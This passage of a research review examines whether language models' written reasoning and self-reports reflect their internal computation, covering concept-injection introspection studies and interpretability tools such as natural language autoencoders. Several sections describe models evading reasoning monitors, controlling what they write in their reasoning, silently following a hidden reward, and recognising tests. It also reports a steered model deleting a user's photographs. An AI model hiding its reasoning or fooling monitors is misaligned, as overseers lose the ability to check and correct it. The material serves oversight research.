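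Reinforcement learning is also a doubtful explanation. GPT-OSS-120B, which Young lists as trained with reinforcement learning, needed only 0.3% of its steps on the reviews. Grok-4's developer hadn't said how it trained the model, so Basu and Chakraborty classified its reasoning mode by how it behaved in their test, and put it in the group without such training. They also cite a study in which rewarding models only for correct answers made their reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful.

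Low scores are ambiguous too, because written reasoning tends to repeat itself. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 on paper might write "7 times 45 is 315" and, two lines later, "315 plus 450 is 765". Deleting the first line doesn't change the answer, because the second line still contains the 315. If the reasoning includes two independent routes to the answer and either is enough, deleting any single sentence leaves one intact and never changes the answer. Two routes could therefore explain GPT-5.4's score of 0.1%, although Basu and Chakraborty reply that it would require at least 1,000.

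Kimi-K2.5 may be an example. It solved 96% of the maths problems with written reasoning and 2% without, yet deleting one sentence almost never mattered. It seems to have needed the text as a whole but no particular sentence. Part of the gap between 96% and 2% probably arose because Kimi failed to answer in the required form, since without reasoning it also got only 3% of the reviews right, far worse than guessing.

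A smaller experiment in the same study is more informative because it changes the task but not the models. When a made-up review contained one obvious clue, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude and GPT-OSS-120B needed 8%, 3% and 18% of their reasoning steps, respectively. When the review mixed praise with criticism, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", they needed 28%, 35% and 30%. The same model can therefore depend more on its written reasoning when the answer is less obvious.

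### When the answer needs the writing

The way these networks work gives good reason to expect this. A standard network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so one forward pass can carry out only a limited number of operations that depend on one another. Suppose the limit is three, and a problem takes a number through 12 operations, each of which needs the result of the one before. The model can't finish in one pass, but it can write down the number it has after three operations, read it back in on the next pass, and repeat this until it reaches the answer on the fourth pass. The numbers it writes after the third, sixth and ninth operations have to be real steps, unless it has memorized the answer or found a shortcut. If the problem has only three operations, the model can write out similar working without needing it.

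This resembles Ericsson and Simon's contrast between multiplying 17 by 45, where people can report intermediate steps, and adding 3 and 4, where they can't. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding 36 and 59 was like adding 3 and 4 is for a person, and its schoolbook explanation was an inference about how someone might have done the sum.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models depend more on their written reasoning as tasks get harder for them. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. Sometimes the model carried on as if the error weren't there, or noticed and corrected it. Other times it followed the error to a wrong answer, which means the answer depended on the text. The last three columns show how often each model followed the error to a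 wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma's original accuracy | Gemma followed the error | Llama followed it | DeepSeek followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on harder questions. The small DeepSeek model, which was trained on reasoning, rarely followed errors and often corrected them, so training matters as well as difficulty.

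Jia and Mu changed numbers in the maths problems but mostly inserted false statements in the other tasks. To separate the effect of the error type from that of the task, they also changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems with many operations. Gemma followed those errors 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% in school maths. This is the best evidence for the pattern, because long sums should require more steps than a forward pass has layers for.

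The exam questions are weaker evidence. Gemma followed errors in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Questions about facts don't usually need a long chain of operations. If a model hasn't learned a fact, it has little basis for rejecting a confidently worded false statement in what looks like its own reasoning, so Gemma may have accepted the text rather than calculated with it. Some of the labels were also wrong. In a random sample of the hard reasoning problems, human readers judged that Gemma had followed the error 24% of the time, compared with 44% according to the researchers' labels. The readers' figure was still higher than the 15% they found for exam questions and the 0% for school maths. None of the three models had more than nine billion parameters, so the results may not apply as well to larger models.

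*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do well. It also cites findings that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and a reader can't tell from the text when they settled.

Jia and Mu note that their test shows only whether the answer depends on the text. Gemma may have ignored an error in an easy problem because it had already solved the problem using the steps it originally wrote down. In that case, its original reasoning would have been accurate even though the answer didn't depend on the text. Tests of faithfulness can therefore disagree without any of them being wrong. Some change the text, while others make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, to see whether its answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that results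 from these two kinds of test are related but don't match, and warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve it on another.

### Working without writing

If written steps matter when a task is too much for a forward pass, we need to know how much a model can do without them. The forum post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* measured this by making Claude Opus 4.5 answer relatively easy competition maths problems immediately. The model solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt included meaningless text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" before the answer. Earlier studies had found that models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler.

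Nobody could learn how the model solved a problem by reading a row of filler numbers. The filler probably helps because the network computes something at every position in the text, and later positions can use the results. The extra positions let it do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of dependent operations, because every result still has to pass through the layers in order.

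Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how long that chain can be, so that developers could report how much step-by-step work a model's design allows without words. A design called *recurrent depth* increases that amount by passing activations through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. In the example with 12 operations, the model could reach the answer in four passes without writing any of the intermediate numbers.

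OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning, compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at doing tasks without written reasoning.

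Recent models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. Forkast reports that scores on OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Anthropic describes its model Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When a model can change its written reasoning on request, that reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached an answer, because a reader can't easily tell whether the prompt or the training has shaped it.

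OpenAI says its findings about Astra come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The company has seen no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text on other subjects, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the other evidence, since a model has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough for it. But how much writing a task needs depends on the model. A problem with 12 dependent operations takes several written steps if a model can do three at a time, and none if it can do all 12 before writing.

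## Whether an AI model can observe its own internal states

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but one false account doesn't show that a model can never observe its own states. People also explain some choices badly and others well. Models are easier to test than people, because researchers can change an internal state, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the model's report changes.

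### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce it equally well from the model's input. It must also come from a *second-order* representation, an internal state about another internal state, such as one representing that the model was guessing when it answered.

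Reports that look like self-knowledge often fail the test of privileged access, meaning they are no more accurate than an outside observer's. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models estimated their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. After writing a deliberately crazy sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence estimated the temperature just as accurately.

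Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a study by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. The model learned from examples to assign new sentences to these groups, which the researchers took as a sign of introspection. But simple classifiers given only the input, before the network had processed it, could predict one version of the groups as well as the model. For the other version, Singh and colleagues changed the groups so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell to about the level of always choosing the larger group.

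Singh and colleagues require more than privileged access, because everything a model does depends on its internal states. A model that judges a film review to be negative uses its activations, but it isn't reporting on them. A program could also print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large, and it would often be right without any representation of itself. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that the second condition holds.

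This is a demanding standard. Singh and colleagues apply it to the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states, and they accept that weaker kinds of self-knowledge are easier to establish. If Carruthers is right that people learn what their own judgments are by interpreting themselves, much of what we call introspection would not meet this standard either.

### Adding a concept to the activations

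The best-known test is *concept injection*, which Lindsey (2026) carried out on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It adds a pattern that represents a concept to a model's activations. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gives a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records the activation just before the answer, and subtracts the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". Suppose activations had only three numbers. If the bread prompt gives (5, 1, 2) and the average is (2, 1, 1), the pattern is (3, 0, 1). Injecting it at strength 2 adds (6, 0, 2), so an activation of (1, 4, 2) becomes (7, 4, 4).

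Lindsey then tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before the question and continues while the model answers. A response counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection by reading its own text.

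Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one, which puts their false alarm rate below about 3%. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and Opus 4.1 answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the model ramble about the concept or write nonsense.

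Lindsey tested whether injections make a model more likely to say yes in general, and found that they did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions the model normally answers no. The model might also claim to detect a thought only as a way to bring up the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

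Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the switched photographs. Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into the record of a conversation as the model's own reply, and in the next turn the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the model's activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model's claim about what it had meant depended partly on its earlier internal states. Someone who can alter those states can therefore make the claim false.

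### Noticing that something is odd

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two very large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. It had no false alarms, but only 30 trials tested for them.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, the concept was "apple" about three quarters of the time. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect its mistakes to be related to that concept, such as "flour" for "bread". Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it reported injections almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept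 much less often when the injection was in later layers. They conclude that the model detects a disturbance without identifying it, and that the injection itself then sometimes causes it to write the right word.

Even the detection is partly a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. With one of the more effective injection settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some real detection remains. But with many other settings, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lindsey's check with ordinary questions would not have caught this tendency to agree.

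Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which only the prompt suggested the concept, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with bread. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both passed the original test, but they often said that these trials contained an injected thought. Because the models may have had no better answer available, the researchers also let them say that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual.

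In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting something unusual can be introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate it into words. This seems right as far as privileged access goes. When Lindsey injects a concept, the text is normal, so an outsider who read it would have nothing to report. The gaslit models may also have been right that their state was unusual and wrong only about the cause, as people often are. But their mistakes remove the best reason to think that they represented an injection as an injection, which Lindsey's design doesn't test directly.

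### How the detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected disturbances. They describe the process in terms of features, which are internal patterns that researchers can measure and switch off. Some features, called gates, push the model to answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of others, called evidence carriers, respond to different kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates.

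Suppose, for example, that a gate's value is 10 minus the total evidence, and the model answers "no" whenever that value is above 5. If three carriers each add 2 to the evidence, the gate falls to 4 and the model answers "yes". The gate has the same value whichever three carriers responded, so this part of the network can detect a disturbance without identifying it. Macar and colleagues found that naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with what Lederman and Mahowald observed from outside the network.

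When they switched off the strongest gates' response to the injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, which is good evidence that the gates are a real step in detection. They also found that injections along opposite directions could both trigger detection, which wouldn't happen if the cause were simply that some concepts point towards "yes". But the circuit resembles the program that prints a warning when a number gets too large, and nothing in it clearly represents the model's own state. It may meet the first of Singh and colleagues' conditions but not the second.

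The ability seems to come from a late stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. Just before this stage, OLMo 3.1 32B reported injections more often when there were none than when there was one, but afterwards it had almost no false alarms. Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in *Latent Introspection* (2026) that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied an injection even though its middle layers showed signs of detecting it, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it has detected nothing. Giving the Qwen model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection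 rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten labelled words and asked the model to identify the word, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. Three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing, though Llama 3.1 8B also picked a word in 37% of trials with no injection. One group of components influenced whether the model reported a change, and another helped select which word it named. When the researchers redirected the second group to a different word, the models most often named that word.

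Finding the position of a disturbance may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences and trained a simple probe to identify it from OLMo 3 32B's later activations. Before the model had been trained, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Early in training, the probe reached 98% while the model itself was still at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 90% of the time. Since even a random network passes along a trace of a large disturbance, a model may only have to learn which trace goes with which sentence. Its answer would then be a real but very narrow report about an internal state.

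### States that change behaviour without being reported

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models, none with more than 15 billion parameters, could not distinguish runs in which their activations had been altered from unaltered runs. In the two models where Ferrara had adjusted the size of the alteration, a probe could distinguish them from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained to report alterations did so almost perfectly, even for directions that weren't used in its training. The information was available, but the untrained models' answers didn't reflect it. However, one untrained model stated lower confidence after an alteration, although its yes-or-no answer never changed.

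In a second study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected into models a pattern that earlier researchers had extracted by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of sadness, fear and similar states. The pattern strongly affected models' behavior. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain pattern and in at most 29% with a sadness pattern. Yet when Ferrara asked what had changed, the model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the pattern active during the question made little difference.

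None of this shows that the model was in pain, and "pain" may be the wrong name for the pattern. In a test on neutral prompts, the pattern made a model write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never words for physical pain, so a model may have been right not to call it pain. But Qwen2.5 32B, in its standard form, said every time that nothing had changed. The shoppers in the stocking study failed in the same way, but in the model's case the experimenter also knew which internal state was responsible.

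### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might know its own habits without being able to detect an injection. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second model did. Like the comparison of choosers with observers, this suggests some privileged access. But as Singh and colleagues point out, the model may only have simulated the situation. If someone asks whether the animal you would name begins with a vowel, you can think of an animal and check its first letter. This gives you an advantage over other people even though you haven't observed how you came up with the animal.

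Later comparisons were less favourable. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and separately measured the probability each model assigned to the sentence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the models seem to have needed only the training data, not access to their own internal states.

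*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models have an advantage on tasks about themselves, without special training. In one task, a model predicts a particular word of its answer, such as the fifth, without writing the answer first. In another, it gives clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word. Across four tasks, models generally did better on themselves than other models did on them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). However, the other models had no training on the tested model's behaviour, so this comparison is easier to win than Binder's. A fresh copy can also understand the clues because it makes the same associations, without either copy observing its own internal states.

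One of their results looks more like foresight. GPT-5.2 predicted what it would decide about ethical dilemmas if it first reasoned in writing, and its predictions were closer to those decisions than its immediate answers were. But the request for a prediction may have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers found that such a request spread another model's attention more widely over the text, which fits this explanation.

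The best evidence of self-knowledge comes from preferences that researchers have trained into a model. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught models to choose between options using randomly generated weights, which the training examples never stated. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately, and more training improved their reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense.

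In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used the same method to have Qwen3 32B choose for invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. The model learned to choose well long before it could report how much weight the character gave each factor. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but only at 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

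Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, one in each pair to report its preferences accurately and the other inaccurately, and measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and for reporting. In the accurate models, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. An accurate model therefore seems to use some of the same stored information for both tasks, which is better evidence of self-observation than a match between its reports and its choices. But the model is still reporting only a preference, and people choosing homes also reported their preferences much better than their method of choosing.

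### What would settle the dispute

Singh and colleagues want experiments in which a second-order process and a simpler one would lead to different reports, and evidence from inside the model that the second-order process exists separately. More accurate reports wouldn't be enough to show this, because the simple warning program could be accurate too. If researchers found a pattern that seemed to represent "my state has been altered", removing it should stop the model from reporting an injection, while the injected concept continued to affect its other answers. Adding the pattern to an undisturbed model should produce false reports in reply to more than one question.

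Such experiments also need the controls that Ferrara combined. Some runs should contain no intervention, and others should contain a random disturbance that disrupts the model's output as much as the intervention does. A copy of the model that sees only the text should also try to give the same report. Without that last control, a model could appear to observe its activations when it is only reading its own odd sentences.

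Another obstacle is that outsiders can't examine the activations of the Claude models that produced Lindsey's best results. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated many of the injection experiments on a wide range of open models and calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, and that companies should have to show that their own models are different. This is reasonable, given outsiders' limited access. The Claude models Lindsey tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may perform differently.

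### From an injected concept to an ordinary answer

Even a model that always detected injections might be unable to explain its answers. An injection is a large disturbance that doesn't belong in the conversation. The steps behind an ordinary answer, such as those Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, are normal activity, so a mechanism that responds to anomalies would probably miss them.

Explaining the sum would also require a much fuller report than Lindsey's test, which a model can pass by saying yes and naming one concept. The model would have to report both partial results and how it combined them. A model could also know that "bread" is active without knowing what the concept does, since it could be active without affecting the answer.

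Models may be able to report some intermediate results but not the operations that connect them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that the model can report when asked what it is thinking about. Claude is less able to report the rest of its processing. Ericsson and Simon gave a similar account of what people can report.

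Addition would be a good test, because researchers already know some of the steps models use. They could ask a model which last digit it had looked up, replace that lookup with a different one, and see whether the report changed along with the answer. They would also have to stop the model from inferring the digit from its answer, for example by asking before it answers.

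## Whether outside tools can recover a model's hidden steps

Researchers can sometimes find a model's steps without relying on its own report, which is how we know that Claude 3.5 Haiku looked up the last digit of 36 + 59 instead of carrying a 1. But an outsider's account can also be fluent and wrong, so it needs checking. Researchers can change the internal state that the account describes and see whether the model's output changes as predicted. They can also test whether the state can be rebuilt from the account alone. This second test is much easier to run on a large scale, but an account can pass it and still be wrong about what the state does.

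### Changing a state to see what it does

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

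To find out, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to an output and how those features affected one another. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped the Texas features.

They then tested this account on the model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". There would be no reason to expect this answer if the model had only memorized "Austin".

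The swap shows that the model used Texas as a step, but not that this was its only route to the answer. Suppose the Texas features add 6 to the model's score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. After the swap, "Sacramento" might score 6 and "Austin" 2, so the answer changes even though the shortcut still works. If the shortcut had added 7, the answer would have stayed "Austin", and the experimenters might have wrongly concluded that Texas contributed nothing.

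A more basic limit is that the graph describes a substitute for Claude. Many of the model's own units are hard to interpret because they seem to do several unrelated jobs, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable network, with 30 million features, to imitate a large part of the model's computation. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they add corrections that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's pattern of which words draw information from which other words, so the graph can't show how the model produces it.

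This is why it matters that Claude itself gave the answer "Sacramento", while the prediction came from the substitute. Šekrst and Geld accept that this makes the test partly independent of the substitute, though the features the researchers manipulated still came from it. Passing the test also doesn't show that an account is the only correct one, since two different algorithms passed a similar test in a small network that Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied.

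The method also fails often. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that describes a model's activations in text anyone can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, which consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, without access to the prompt. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

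If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The reconstructor learns by moving its output closer to h. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, because training reinforces the descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

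Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from always guessing the average. If that error is 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of writing and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these descriptions before rewarding good reconstructions, and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of the descriptions.

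The researchers tried the tool on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme "rabbit" before it starts the second line. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the line break, the verbalizer's text also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break.

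This worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained on the layer where the earlier work had found the plan. So an edit may fail only because the tool was applied to the wrong layer.

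The tool was more useful in a case where nobody knew the answer. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one conversation where it replied in Russian, the verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same early signs in four other conversations, each with a different language. They began to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples. Those examples are much better evidence of the cause than the texts that gave the researchers the idea.

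Many of the details in these texts are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, but only 28% of its claims about named things and 24% about details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the texts for repeated themes.

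Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more training improved reconstruction but left the rate of false claims roughly flat. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and Turner found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% once training began to reward reconstruction. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also reports that unsupported details increased under the standard method. Training on distributions of possible activations instead of single activations limited the increase.

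### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even if every detail about the prompt were correct, Šekrst and Geld would still object to calling these texts explanations. They imagine a text saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" identifies the activation, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The part about softening bad news is a claim about what the activation does. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new wording led the reconstructor to a different activation.

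An experiment by Zhang and Turner supports this. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way and started another on descriptions they had asked Claude to make false. The second ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the first, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. This may be because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder using only the paragraph about the last word, it still reached 0.67.

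These claims were about the passage, so anyone can check them, while Šekrst and Geld worry mainly about claims describing what a state does. But if the score doesn't ensure that the checkable claims are true, there is little reason to expect it to ensure that the others are. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

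Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will understand the text correctly. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "mouse" and "rabbit" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every reconstruction and every score would stay the same, but a human reader would think the model was planning to write about a mouse when it was planning to write about a rabbit.

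The proof shows only what could happen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely reduced the score, which makes an elaborate secret code unlikely. This result doesn't rule out a simple swap, though, because a paraphrase could keep the word "rabbit".

Šekrst and Geld argue that the rhyme experiment does not refute them, even though changing a word in the text changed what the model wrote. They say that changing the word to "mouse" only makes the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that the researchers learned what this activation does by watching the model. This was an intervention, like the swap of Texas for California, and it did not use the reconstruction score.

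Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's texts and added the resulting difference to the model's activation at the end of the formula. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to that activation. This is a better example than the rhyme edit, which might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, because this edit didn't contain the new answer.

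Šekrst and Geld think the model may have responded to the edit as if it were a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not that the state was originally a belief about rewards. To test this, researchers could remove the formula, ask for an even number and add the same difference. If the model gave an odd number, the edit would be working as a new instruction. The original result is also fragile, because the effect of the formula didn't appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

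Šekrst and Geld are right about the reconstruction score despite the steering experiments, but those experiments show how researchers could check an individual claim. Šekrst and Geld propose doing this routinely. Researchers would edit a claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, they would mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

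This works best for a claim that predicts something definite, such as a rhyme. The claim that a model believes it is being tested is harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the verbalizer's texts suggested such a belief on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. The figure fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from a pattern for being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results. Researchers would also have to show that the state changes what the model does, since a model could recognize a test without behaving any differently.

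### How much a reader can learn

The texts could still be useful if they helped readers tell true accounts of a model from false ones. Denamganaï tested this with conversations involving two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a program wrote a true account and then made false versions by changing one or two claims. Another language model read the autoencoder's text and tried to pick the true account.

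When the texts were used to separate true claims about a conversation from false ones, the scores were 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, on a scale where 0% means doing no better than with a text about an unrelated conversation and 100% means perfect. With the conversation itself, the scores were between 92% and 100%. When the task was only to match Qwen's texts to the right conversation, the scores were between 58% and 74%. The texts identified the conversation much better than they separated true claims about it from false ones, as Šekrst and Geld would expect.

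Anyone can check all of those claims by reading the conversation, without an autoencoder. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint had caused the model's answer, which the conversation doesn't show. A simple probe could detect this in the activations of both models, but the autoencoders' texts never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little from them about its effect.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Better autoencoder designs and longer training hardly helped readers tell whether a misleading mark had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe, which was tested on different tasks and models, shows that in some cases the activations do contain the information and the verbalizer leaves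 it out.

Their other results are more encouraging. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book, from the autoencoder's texts than from the original writing. The model had apparently picked up information that it couldn't report when asked directly. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did even better from the original writing alone. Bazzani and Mossing also made the texts more accurate by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training. Reading several layers at once made the texts better at naming a concept the researchers had injected.

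They also had Qwen answer maths problems without writing any working, and checked whether the autoencoder's text mentioned a plausible method. It did so less often later in training than early on, even though reconstruction kept improving. An autoencoder with a higher reconstruction score can therefore be worse at revealing hidden steps.

### Asking another model

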